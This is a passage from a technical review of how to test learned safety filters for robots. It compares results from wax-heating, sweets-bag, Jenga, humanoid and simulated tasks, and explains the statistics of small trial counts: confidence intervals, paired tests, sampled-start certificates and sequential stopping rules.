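|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised information | 0.221 | 0.853 | 0.15 |
| F1 of predictions 16 steps ahead | 0.899 | 0.986 | 0.943 |
| Pans lifted, of 20 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Temperature at intervention | 68.7 ± 6.1°C | 70.9 ± 1.5°C | 67.4 ± 4.2°C |

The camera-only filter intervened at 68.7°C on average, which is below the limit, so it probably acted in time in most trials. But its fallback policy left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. Kim and colleagues had picked the best-performing saved version of each filter, so the failures were not simply due to testing a version saved at a bad point in training.

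The third model's images carried no more information about the current temperature than the first model's, and its filter intervened earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. Yet it lifted the pan every time. Recognising when to act is therefore a separate ability from choosing the right action. Timing the intervention requires an estimate of how close the wax is to overheating, while choosing the action only requires the fallback policy to have learned that lifting the pan is less dangerous than leaving it.

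The camera-only model had not learned this. In one recorded sequence, the arm lifted the pan safely, but the model predicted that the wax would overheat. Across all predictions 16 steps ahead, the camera-only model missed about 18% of overheatings and the model with infrared missed about 20%. But the camera-only model gave false alarms for 17% of safe outcomes, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. If lifting and waiting both appear to end in failure, the value function doesn't steer the fallback policy towards lifting. False alarms can therefore make a filter unsafe as well as overcautious. The experiment doesn't establish whether infrared training improved the latent state itself or the prediction of how actions change it.

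### Ranking the actions available in one state

The wax task has one obvious corrective action. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, instead tested the choice of action in simulated tasks where a robot arm has many options. The task policies were vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models can propose several different movements from the same state. A violation meant pushing an object not involved in the task by more than 5 mm, using excessive force, or tilting a carried object too far.

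Bolla's filter first simulates the movement the policy would make. If that movement would cause a violation, the filter simulates 15 alternatives from the same policy and chooses the one with the fewest violations. If every candidate is unsafe, it tries two fallback motions, lifting the arm straight up or lifting it away from the nearest object. With an exact copy of the simulator as its world model, the filter raised the safety rate in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points.

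He then trained neural networks, called critics, to predict violations without the simulator. On candidates pooled from many states, the critics given the proposed movement had an area under the ROC curve of 0.778 to 0.864. When they ranked the 16 candidates within one state, the area fell to between 0.551 and 0.560, where 0.5 is guessing. A critic given the state but not the movement scored 0.864 on the pooled test.

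Suppose a critic scores ten candidate actions at a dangerous state, eight of them unsafe, and ten at a calm state, all safe. If it gives every candidate at a state the same score, and the calm state gets the safer score, it ranks 80 of the 96 pairs of unsafe and safe candidates correctly and ties on the other 16. Its pooled area is 0.92, but its scores don't distinguish between actions at the dangerous state, the only place where the choice matters.

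The critics had few examples from which to learn such distinctions. Only 1,641 of their 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe candidates, and all came from one policy. More varied data might produce better rankings. But ranking was also more fragile than detection when Bolla added errors to the object positions given to the exact simulator. At a median error of 2.35 mm, the simulator still detected unsafe movements well, with an area of 0.95. It then picked a safe alternative in 61% of cases, down from 100%, while guessing would do so in 28%.

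Ranking the alternatives perfectly doesn't help if they are all unsafe. On one benchmark, in 43% of the decisions where the intended movement was unsafe, all 64 sampled alternatives were unsafe too. Bolla also tried a simpler filter that skipped the alternatives and used only the two fallback motions. Its safety rate was within 0.8 points of the full filter's on one benchmark and within 3.5 points on another. The simpler filter still used the exact simulator to check that a fallback motion was better than the intended one, so the result supports simple fallbacks but doesn't remove the need for accurate prediction.

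### The same filter under different task policies

The task policy largely determines which states a filter must handle. Seo and colleagues tested their two block-task filters with several task policies. Dreamer learned by trial and error in simulation, and the filters were trained on data from its runs. The diffusion policy learned to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. LOMPO learned from recorded data, with a penalty for entering unfamiliar situations. The table gives the share of runs that ended in failure.

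| Setting and task policy | No filter | Ordinary latent filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, Dreamer | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Normal, diffusion | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Normal, LOMPO | 63% | not tested | 26% |
| Hard, Dreamer | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Hard, diffusion | 58% | 62% | 31% |
| Hard, LOMPO | 95% | not tested | 36% |

In the normal setting, the ordinary filter prevents about a quarter of failures with the Dreamer policy but adds failures with the diffusion policy. The four-point rise in the hard setting is small enough to be chance. A tester who used only the Dreamer policy would have concluded that this filter helps. The results probably differ because the diffusion policy visits states unlike those in the world model's training data. Seo and colleagues use the world model's average loss per run as a sign of unfamiliar states, and without a filter this loss was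 59 with Dreamer and 90 with the diffusion policy.

The uncertainty-aware filter reduces failures in all six rows. With the diffusion policy in the normal setting, however, incompletions rose from 4% to 28%, so safe successes increased only from 52% to 57%.

The filter of Sue and colleagues was much less sensitive to the task policy. They trained it alongside one task policy for the Dubins car, then also used it with four other policies, including one that steered at random. The safety rate was 100% with four of the five policies and 98.8% with the other. Their cautious choice of threshold probably explains some of this consistency. In theory the threshold should be zero, but they set it to 67, and the original task policy's average reward fell from 46 to 7.

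On the real robot hand, Chuang and colleagues tested their continuous correction with two task policies, each over 1,200 goals. The correction reduced drops from 16 to 4 with the policy that located the object by motion capture, and from 88 to 46 with a weaker policy that used a depth camera on the wrist. It prevented more drops with the weaker policy (42 against 12) but a smaller share of that policy's drops (48% against 75%). Each version of the filter had the same sensors as its task policy, so poorer sensing may explain the smaller share.

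A task policy that trains with its filter active, as in *Turning Safety into Competence*, adapts to that filter, so replacing the filter afterwards would leave the policy adapted to interventions that no longer happen. States recorded without a filter are also a poor test set for a monitor, because they include crashes that the filter would have prevented and leave out the situations that follow an intervention.

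Seo and colleagues propose a check during use that makes the robot halt and ask for human help if even the fallback action leads to a prediction on which their networks disagree too much. In their block-tower task, the filter carried on when the target block had a new colour, because disagreement stayed below the limit, and halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. The check can only catch unfamiliar situations that cause enough disagreement, and halting is safe only if the robot can stand still without causing harm.

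### Safe runs with an untested monitor

Safe runs do not reliably show that the monitor is good, either. The third wax filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its images showed little about the temperature. The task policy never removed the pan by itself, so lifting it was always the right action eventually. A filter that ignored the images and lifted the pan after a fixed time could have matched that lift rate.

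If the task policy proposes nothing hazardous, even a monitor that always answers "safe" gets a perfect safety rate. Sue and colleagues met this problem in their simplest simulation, where a point moves along a line and must stay within 2 m of the centre. The goal was at 1.8 m, so the task policy stayed safe just by reaching it. They therefore moved on to the Dubins car. Its shortest route crosses the forbidden area, and it nearly always failed without the filter.

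Difficult goals do not necessarily make a demanding test of safety. Chuang and colleagues deliberately gave the robot hand difficult goals, most of them outside its training range, and expected a severe test. Without the filter, the hand reached between 28 and 42 of 50 goals, depending on the object, but dropped an object only twice in all. With the filter, it also dropped an object twice. They suggest that the task policy already tended to avoid drops because its training had penalised them.

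Running the same task policy without the filter shows how much danger the filter had to prevent. When that is too risky on hardware, a tester can replay the policy's proposed actions in a simulator and count the hazardous ones. If there are almost none, the filter needs a second test with a riskier task policy.

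## What a limited number of trials can show, in simulation and on hardware

Testers measure what a filter adds by counting failures with and without it. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that hardware tests usually have 10 to 60 runs per setting, because someone has to reset the scene after each run and large neural networks are slow to compute each movement. With so few runs, chance alone can make one filter look much better than another.

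### Intervals for a failure rate

Suppose each run fails with the same probability p, and no run influences another. The number of failures K in n runs then follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The model fits a robot test if the tester draws each starting state independently from one distribution, as Snyder and colleagues assume. The value of p then depends on that distribution and the task policy as well as the filter.

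A tester who has seen k failures can give a 95% confidence interval for p, a range whose method captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook formula, with f = k/n, is f ± 1.96 × √[f(1 − f)/n]. It breaks down when failures are rare. After zero failures it gives a range from 0 to 0, as if the robot were perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[ f + z²/(2n) ± z × √( f(1 − f)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

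The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper end is the p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the p at which k or more failures would have that probability. It contains the true p at least 95% of the time, so it tends to be the wider of the two. The table gives both intervals for three results from filtered robots.

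| Test | Failures | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of sweets, real arm | 4 of 15 | 11% to 52% | 8% to 55% |
| Jenga tower, real arm | 4 of 50 | 3% to 19% | 2% to 19% |
| Block task, simulated | 200 of 1,000 | 18% to 23% | 18% to 23% |

The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Even 1,000 runs of each filter may not be enough to rank two filters. In the simulated block task of Seo and colleagues, the filter based on total uncertainty failed in 18% of runs and the one based on network disagreement in 20%. Their Wilson intervals are 15.7% to 20.5% and 17.6% to 22.6%, so the difference in failures could be due to chance. The difference in incompletions, 28% against 8%, is too large to be explained by chance.

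### Runs without a failure

The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure probability that n clean runs leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the wax filter that lifted the pan in all 20 trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 15% on the probability of failing to lift it, and the exact formula gives 13.9%. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

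A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A tester who wants to show a failure rate below 1% needs 299 runs if none fail, 473 if one fails, or 628 if two fail. The tester has to fix the number of runs beforehand. Otherwise they could keep going after each failure until the bound happened to fall below the target.

A very short series of trials shows almost nothing about failure rates. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a recorded action sequence known to cause a spill, using bags and a background absent from their filter's training data. Nothing spilled from bags of two new colours, or from the usual bag on a black cloth. Even if those three conditions shared one failure probability, three clean runs would only put an upper bound of 63% on it. The failures are more informative, because one spill is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The filter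 did not prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer than the bags used in training.

### Certificates from sampled starts

The same arithmetic can certify a learned safe set, meaning the states that a value function labels safe. The tester draws N random starts from the set in simulation and lets the fallback policy steer from each. If no run fails, the tester can state with confidence 1 − β that the policy fails from at most a share ε of the set, provided that

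(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

The required N is about ln(1/β)/ε.

| Largest failing share (ε) | Starts for 95% confidence | Starts for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 132 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |

The formula does not include the number of state variables, so the method works on systems far too large for a grid solver. Raising the confidence requires few additional runs, but making ε ten times smaller requires ten times as many runs.

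Most learned sets contain some states from which the policy fails. Scenario optimisation, a method from control theory, handles them by shrinking the set until it excludes every sampled failure. Suppose a tester runs the policy from 1,375 starting states with learned values above zero, and three runs crash, from states with values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11. The tester raises the threshold to 0.11 and certifies only states above it. With 99.9999% confidence, at most 1% of starts drawn from the original distribution both lie above the new threshold and lead to a crash. This 1% is a share of the original set, so if only half of that set lies above the new threshold, up to 2% of the certified states could fail.

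The tester could instead set the threshold at 0.05 and accept one known failure above it. The certified set would be larger, but the bound would rise from 1% to about 1.2%.

Conformal verification sets the same kind of threshold by ranking the sampled starts. As in the calibration of monitors, its basic guarantee holds only on average over possible samples. The true error rate varies from sample to sample, following a beta distribution. This distribution gives a bound for a single sample, which matches the bound from scenario optimisation when both methods leave the same number of failures above the threshold.

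Seo and colleagues give this distribution for their detector of unfamiliar situations. On the real arm, they calibrated it with 30 recordings and a 10% limit on the share of familiar recordings wrongly flagged. A recording is flagged if more than a tenth of its steps look unfamiliar. The expected rate of wrong flags is 3/31, or 9.7%, but with only 30 recordings there is a 41% chance that the true rate exceeds 10% and a 5% chance that it exceeds about 20%.

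A certificate holds only for the distribution the starts were drawn from. In the Dubins car test with about 10,000 safe starts, 181 put the car in front of the obstacle. A fallback policy that crashed from all 181 of those would fail from only 1.8% of the starts, so it could be certified at a 2% failure rate. But it would be useless in a filter that switches to it mainly when the car is facing an obstacle.

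If the failure probability is at most ε under the sampling distribution, and no state is more than c times as likely in use as in sampling, the failure probability in use is at most c × ε. With ε = 1% and c = 50, this bound is 50%, which is too weak to be much of a guarantee. The tester can sample from the states where the filter intervenes, but the certificate then depends on the task policy that produced those states.

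The certificate also covers only the simulator and run length used in the test. If a designer retrains the filter and tests it on fresh samples until one version passes, the chance of a false certificate can grow in proportion to the number of attempts. With β at one in a million, that chance is still no more than one in 10,000 after 100 attempts, which is a good reason for doing the extra runs that a small β requires.

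### Two filters from the same starts

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two filters were equally safe. When each filter is tested from its own random starts, Fisher's exact test computes the p-value from the two failure counts. When both use the same starts, a paired test is usually more sensitive because it removes variation in the difficulty of the starts.

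McNemar's exact test ignores the starts where both filters fail or both succeed. Let b be the number of starts where only the first fails and c the number where only the second does. If the filters are equally safe, each of these b + c starts is as likely to go against one as the other, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is

p-value = 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c)), where X is the number of heads in b + c fair tosses

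In the simulated block task of Nakamura and colleagues, red blocks fell in 18 of 50 runs without a filter and in 10 of 50 with the latent filter. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.12. If both series used the same 50 positions, as the description suggests, the result of a paired test depends on how many positions led to failure in both series, which cannot be worked out from the totals.

| Failed in both series | Failed only without filter | Failed only with filter | p-value |
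|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 18 | 10 | 0.18 |

The same two totals could be strong or weak evidence for the filter. A list of outcomes for each start would show which, and it would take only 50 lines.

### Grids and repeated scenes

The binomial model does not describe every simulation. Nakamura and colleagues tested their two Dubins car fallback policies from a fixed grid of 250 states, and 240 and 246 runs stayed safe. The simulated car has no noise, so repeating the test would give the same counts, and the difference of six is exact for those 250 states. The Wilson intervals would be 92.8% to 97.8% and 96.0% to 99.4%, but their overlap is not evidence that the difference is due to chance, because nobody drew the states at random.

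The grid doesn't show how the policies behave between its points. Failures tend to form continuous regions along the edge of the unsafe set, so the error depends on the grid spacing and the shape of those regions, which the binomial formula doesn't include. The tester can draw random states instead, or shift the whole grid by a random offset several times and see how much the rate varies.

Neither remedy accounts for variation between training runs. Training the networks again from another random seed might produce a better or worse policy. In the point-on-a-line test, one method's safety rate had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points over three training runs. To generalise about a training method, a tester has to repeat the training as well as the test runs.

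A large number of runs can also contain less information than it seems. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a hand-designed filter that keeps a robot arm away from a moving object. For each type of motion there were 624 runs, made up of 48 starts in each of 13 scenes. Runs in the same scene tend to have similar outcomes. With m runs per scene and a correlation ρ between them, n runs are worth about

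n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For ρ = 0.1, the 624 runs are worth about 109.

Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore average the difference between two filters within each scene and treat the scene averages as the data. They then run a permutation test, swapping the filters' labels in randomly chosen scenes and recording how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. Over six types of motion, the new filter had collisions in 27.3% of runs and an existing filter, AEGIS, in 35.7%, a significant difference. The new filter also finished more tasks without a collision (50.4% against 44.9%), but this difference was not significant even with 3,744 runs per filter, because the runs came from only 17 scenes.

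The same study distinguishes "no significant difference" from "no difference". The robot finished 62.9% of its tasks without a filter and 61.4% with the new one, which was not a significant difference. Agarwal and Raghunathan had decided beforehand to call two rates equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within three percentage points of zero. This interval did not, so it is still unclear whether the filter reduces task completion.

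A real robot arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.011 if all 32 runs are independent. But the runs came from four tasks, and there are only 16 ways to swap the filter labels task by task, so a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125. Agarwal and Raghunathan report the counts without a test because the sample was small and a person moved the hazard by hand.

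### Fifteen bags of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues needed a task policy that would spill sweets often enough to test their filter on the real arm. They trained one on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside. The policy learned this grip without any sign that it was dangerous, but the bag was open in the test.

They report spill rates of 73.4% without the filter and 26.4% with it, a drop of 63.6%. Each rate comes from 15 runs, and the paper mentions four failures with the filter. The nearest count for the unfiltered policy is 11 of 15, or 73.3%. Going from 11 failures to 4 is a drop of 7/11, which is exactly 63.6%, so the counts agree with the headline figure. (Four of 15 is 26.7%, so the printed 26.4% is slightly off.)

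Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.027. The Wilson intervals for the spill rates, 48% to 89% without the filter and 11% to 52% with it, overlap slightly, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a significant difference. Combining the two intervals gives a 95% interval for the reduction of about 11 to 69 percentage points. The filter very probably helps, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The difference would also not have been significant at the 5% level (p = 0.066) if one spill without the filter had been a safe run, or if one safe run with the filter had been a spill.

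The filtered failures were also less severe, which strengthens the case for the filter. Three of the four spilled a single sweet and the fourth spilled 24% of the bag, while the unfiltered policy often spilled around 85%. Nakamura and colleagues plot how many runs spilled more than each percentage of the bag, so readers can choose their own definition of failure. If failure meant spilling more than 5% of the bag, the filter would have failed once in 15 runs.

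In the control, a well-trained policy had one single-sweet spill in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it. The 95% interval for the difference in spill rate runs from −24 to +24 percentage points, so the filter could have made this policy noticeably worse or better without the test showing it.

The 15 runs per method include only attempts in which the robot grasped the bag. Leaving out missed grasps makes sense for measuring spills, since a bag that stays on the table cannot spill, but the filter was active during the grasp and could have affected which attempts succeeded. If it had caused five missed grasps in 20 attempts, counting every attempt would lower the spill rate from 27% to 20% and the rate of safe lifts from 73% to 55%. Reports of such tests should therefore give the number of missed grasps for each method. The exclusion made no difference with the strong policy, because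 the robot grasped the bag in each of its first 15 attempts.

### Fifty recorded Jenga failures

In the replay test mentioned earlier, Seo and colleagues used 50 recordings of the arm toppling a Jenga tower as it tried to pull out a block. The ordinary latent filter failed on 41 of the 50 (a rate of 0.82 ± 0.11), and the uncertainty-aware filter failed on 4 (0.08 ± 0.08). The margins match the standard 95% interval for a proportion.

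Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, because a paired test gives a p-value below one in a million however the failures overlap. But every sequence had ended in a collapse, so nearly every intervention could only help. A filter that froze the arm at the first step would have had 0 failures in 50 trials and beaten both. The trials therefore can't show how often a filter raises false alarms or whether the arm could still have extracted the block.

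Replaying successful sequences as well would have supplied that information, as in the tomato-throwing test described earlier. The team had recorded 480 successful sequences for training and could have recorded a few dozen more for the test. A replay would still differ from ordinary use, in which a person or a task policy would adjust after the filter moved the arm. The recorded actions are small changes in the gripper's position, so after such a move the remaining actions start from the wrong place.

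The two filters also had different thresholds, 0.05 for the uncertainty-aware filter and 0.2 for the ordinary one. Seo and colleagues raised the ordinary filter's threshold because its values were too optimistic, and at a low threshold it would have intervened too rarely for a useful comparison. The higher threshold favoured the ordinary filter, so it cannot explain why that filter did worse. But without successful sequences, nobody can tell how many false alarms each threshold causes, and the filters were not compared at equal caution.

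### Ten layouts for a humanoid robot

Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, tested six learned filters on a Unitree G1, a walking robot 1.32 m tall. The filters used a camera, a laser scanner (LiDAR) or both, each with and without a world model. Li randomly generated ten layouts, each with a start, a goal and a plastic bin, and used the same ten for every filter. The bin stood close to the straight path from start to goal so that the robot would hit it without a filter, which happened in all ten layouts.

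Li trained the filters in simulation, tested them on the real robot, then fine-tuned them on 157 recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control and repeated the test. The table gives the number of layouts out of ten.

| Filter | Collisions before | Collisions after | Goals reached before | Goals reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera | 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
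| Camera, world model | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| LiDAR | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| LiDAR, world model | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Both sensors | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Both, world model | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The unfiltered robot always collided, so these totals are enough for a paired test against it. After fine-tuning, the filter with both sensors avoided nine collisions (p = 0.004). The camera-only filter without a world model avoided two collisions before fine-tuning (p = 0.5) and five after (p = 0.06).

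Ten layouts are too few to rank the filters against each other. After fine-tuning, the camera-only filter had five collisions and the filter with both sensors had one. Even if that one collision happened in a layout where the camera-only filter also collided, the most favourable case, the paired p-value is 0.125. Li concludes that both sensors together work better than either alone, but the filter with both reached only one more goal than the LiDAR-only filter in ten layouts and had the same number of collisions. The comparisons before and after fine-tuning have the same weakness. The largest improvement, from eight collisions to four, has a p-value of at least 0.125. All six filters improved, which is encouraging, but they shared the layouts and the new training data, so the six improvements are not independent evidence.

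A confidence interval is meaningful here because the layouts were chosen at random. One collision in ten trials gives an exact interval of 0.3% to 45% for the collision rate in layouts with a bin in the way. Measuring false alarms would require walks without an obstacle, although this test reveals a filter that freezes the robot, because the robot would reach no goals.

The filters learned to stay at least 1 m from obstacles, but the test counted only collisions. After fine-tuning, the average closest distance to the centre of the bin was between 0.49 and 0.68 m, so the average run was a failure by the definition used in training. In Li's simulated tests, the unfiltered robot has a success rate of 0.55 and a collision rate of 0.49. Success requires a run without collisions, so the two rates cannot add up to more than 1, and at least one of them must have been counted differently from how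 the thesis defines it.

### Running the trials

Confidence intervals account for chance variation under constant conditions, but not for a change in the laboratory. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot policy that folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts, which gives a Wilson interval of 43% to 82%. After the laboratory was reorganised, the same policy failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions. If the researchers had tested one policy before the reorganisation and another after it, they could have mistaken the effect of the reorganisation for a difference between the policies.

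They therefore recommend alternating between policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which is running. Hiding this is harder with safety filters than with ordinary policies, because an abrupt override can reveal that the filter is running. A second person could still score the outcomes from video without knowing the order of the runs.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend restoring each starting position with marks on the table or by overlaying a reference image on the camera view. In their shirt test, two policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who gave one policy more of the easy positions could have wrongly concluded that it was much better. Using the same positions for both policies prevents this, but results from five hand-picked positions apply only to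 those five. Drawing the positions at random once and reusing them for every filter, as Li did, allows both a paired test and an interval.

The criteria for failure need the same care. When three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate and then tip the cup over on the table, two called it a failure and one a success. The researchers advise having the designer of the behaviour write detailed criteria before the test and someone else do the scoring, so that any gaps in the wording become apparent. The person who recorded the demonstrations should not run the evaluation, because they know how to arrange the scene in the robot's favour.

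A tester also has to decide in advance when to stop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, a test with separate random starts needs about 200 runs per filter. Snyder and colleagues point out that starting with only 10 runs, looking at the p-value and adding 10 more if the result is unclear invalidates an ordinary test, because each look is another chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% level, the chance of declaring a difference between two filters with the same failure rate is about 14% in large samples.

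Their alternative, STEP, is a sequential test designed for checking results repeatedly as they come in. The tester sets a limit on the false-positive rate and a maximum number of runs in advance. After each pair of runs, the test uses each policy's number of successes and the number of runs so far to declare the first policy better, declare the second better, or continue. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, it declares no winner. When the two policies have equal success rates, the false-positive rate stays below the chosen limit, whatever that shared success rate is. STEP needed up to 32% fewer runs than the best earlier sequential tests. It works for any outcome with two values, so it could also compare failure rates. On hardware, stopping early also avoids further crashes with the worse filter.

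A stopping rule does not bias the p-value if it does not depend on the outcome being tested. Nakamura and colleagues met this condition by stopping after 15 successful grasps, regardless of the number of spills. Excluding missed grasps is a separate issue, which a report can resolve by listing every attempt and the reason for leaving any out. Agarwal and Raghunathan keep every run in the totals, including those in which the filter was inactive. In six of 624 runs with one type of hazard motion, the system misidentified the hazard and guarded the wrong object. Leaving those runs out would have hidden a failure that users of the robot would also face.
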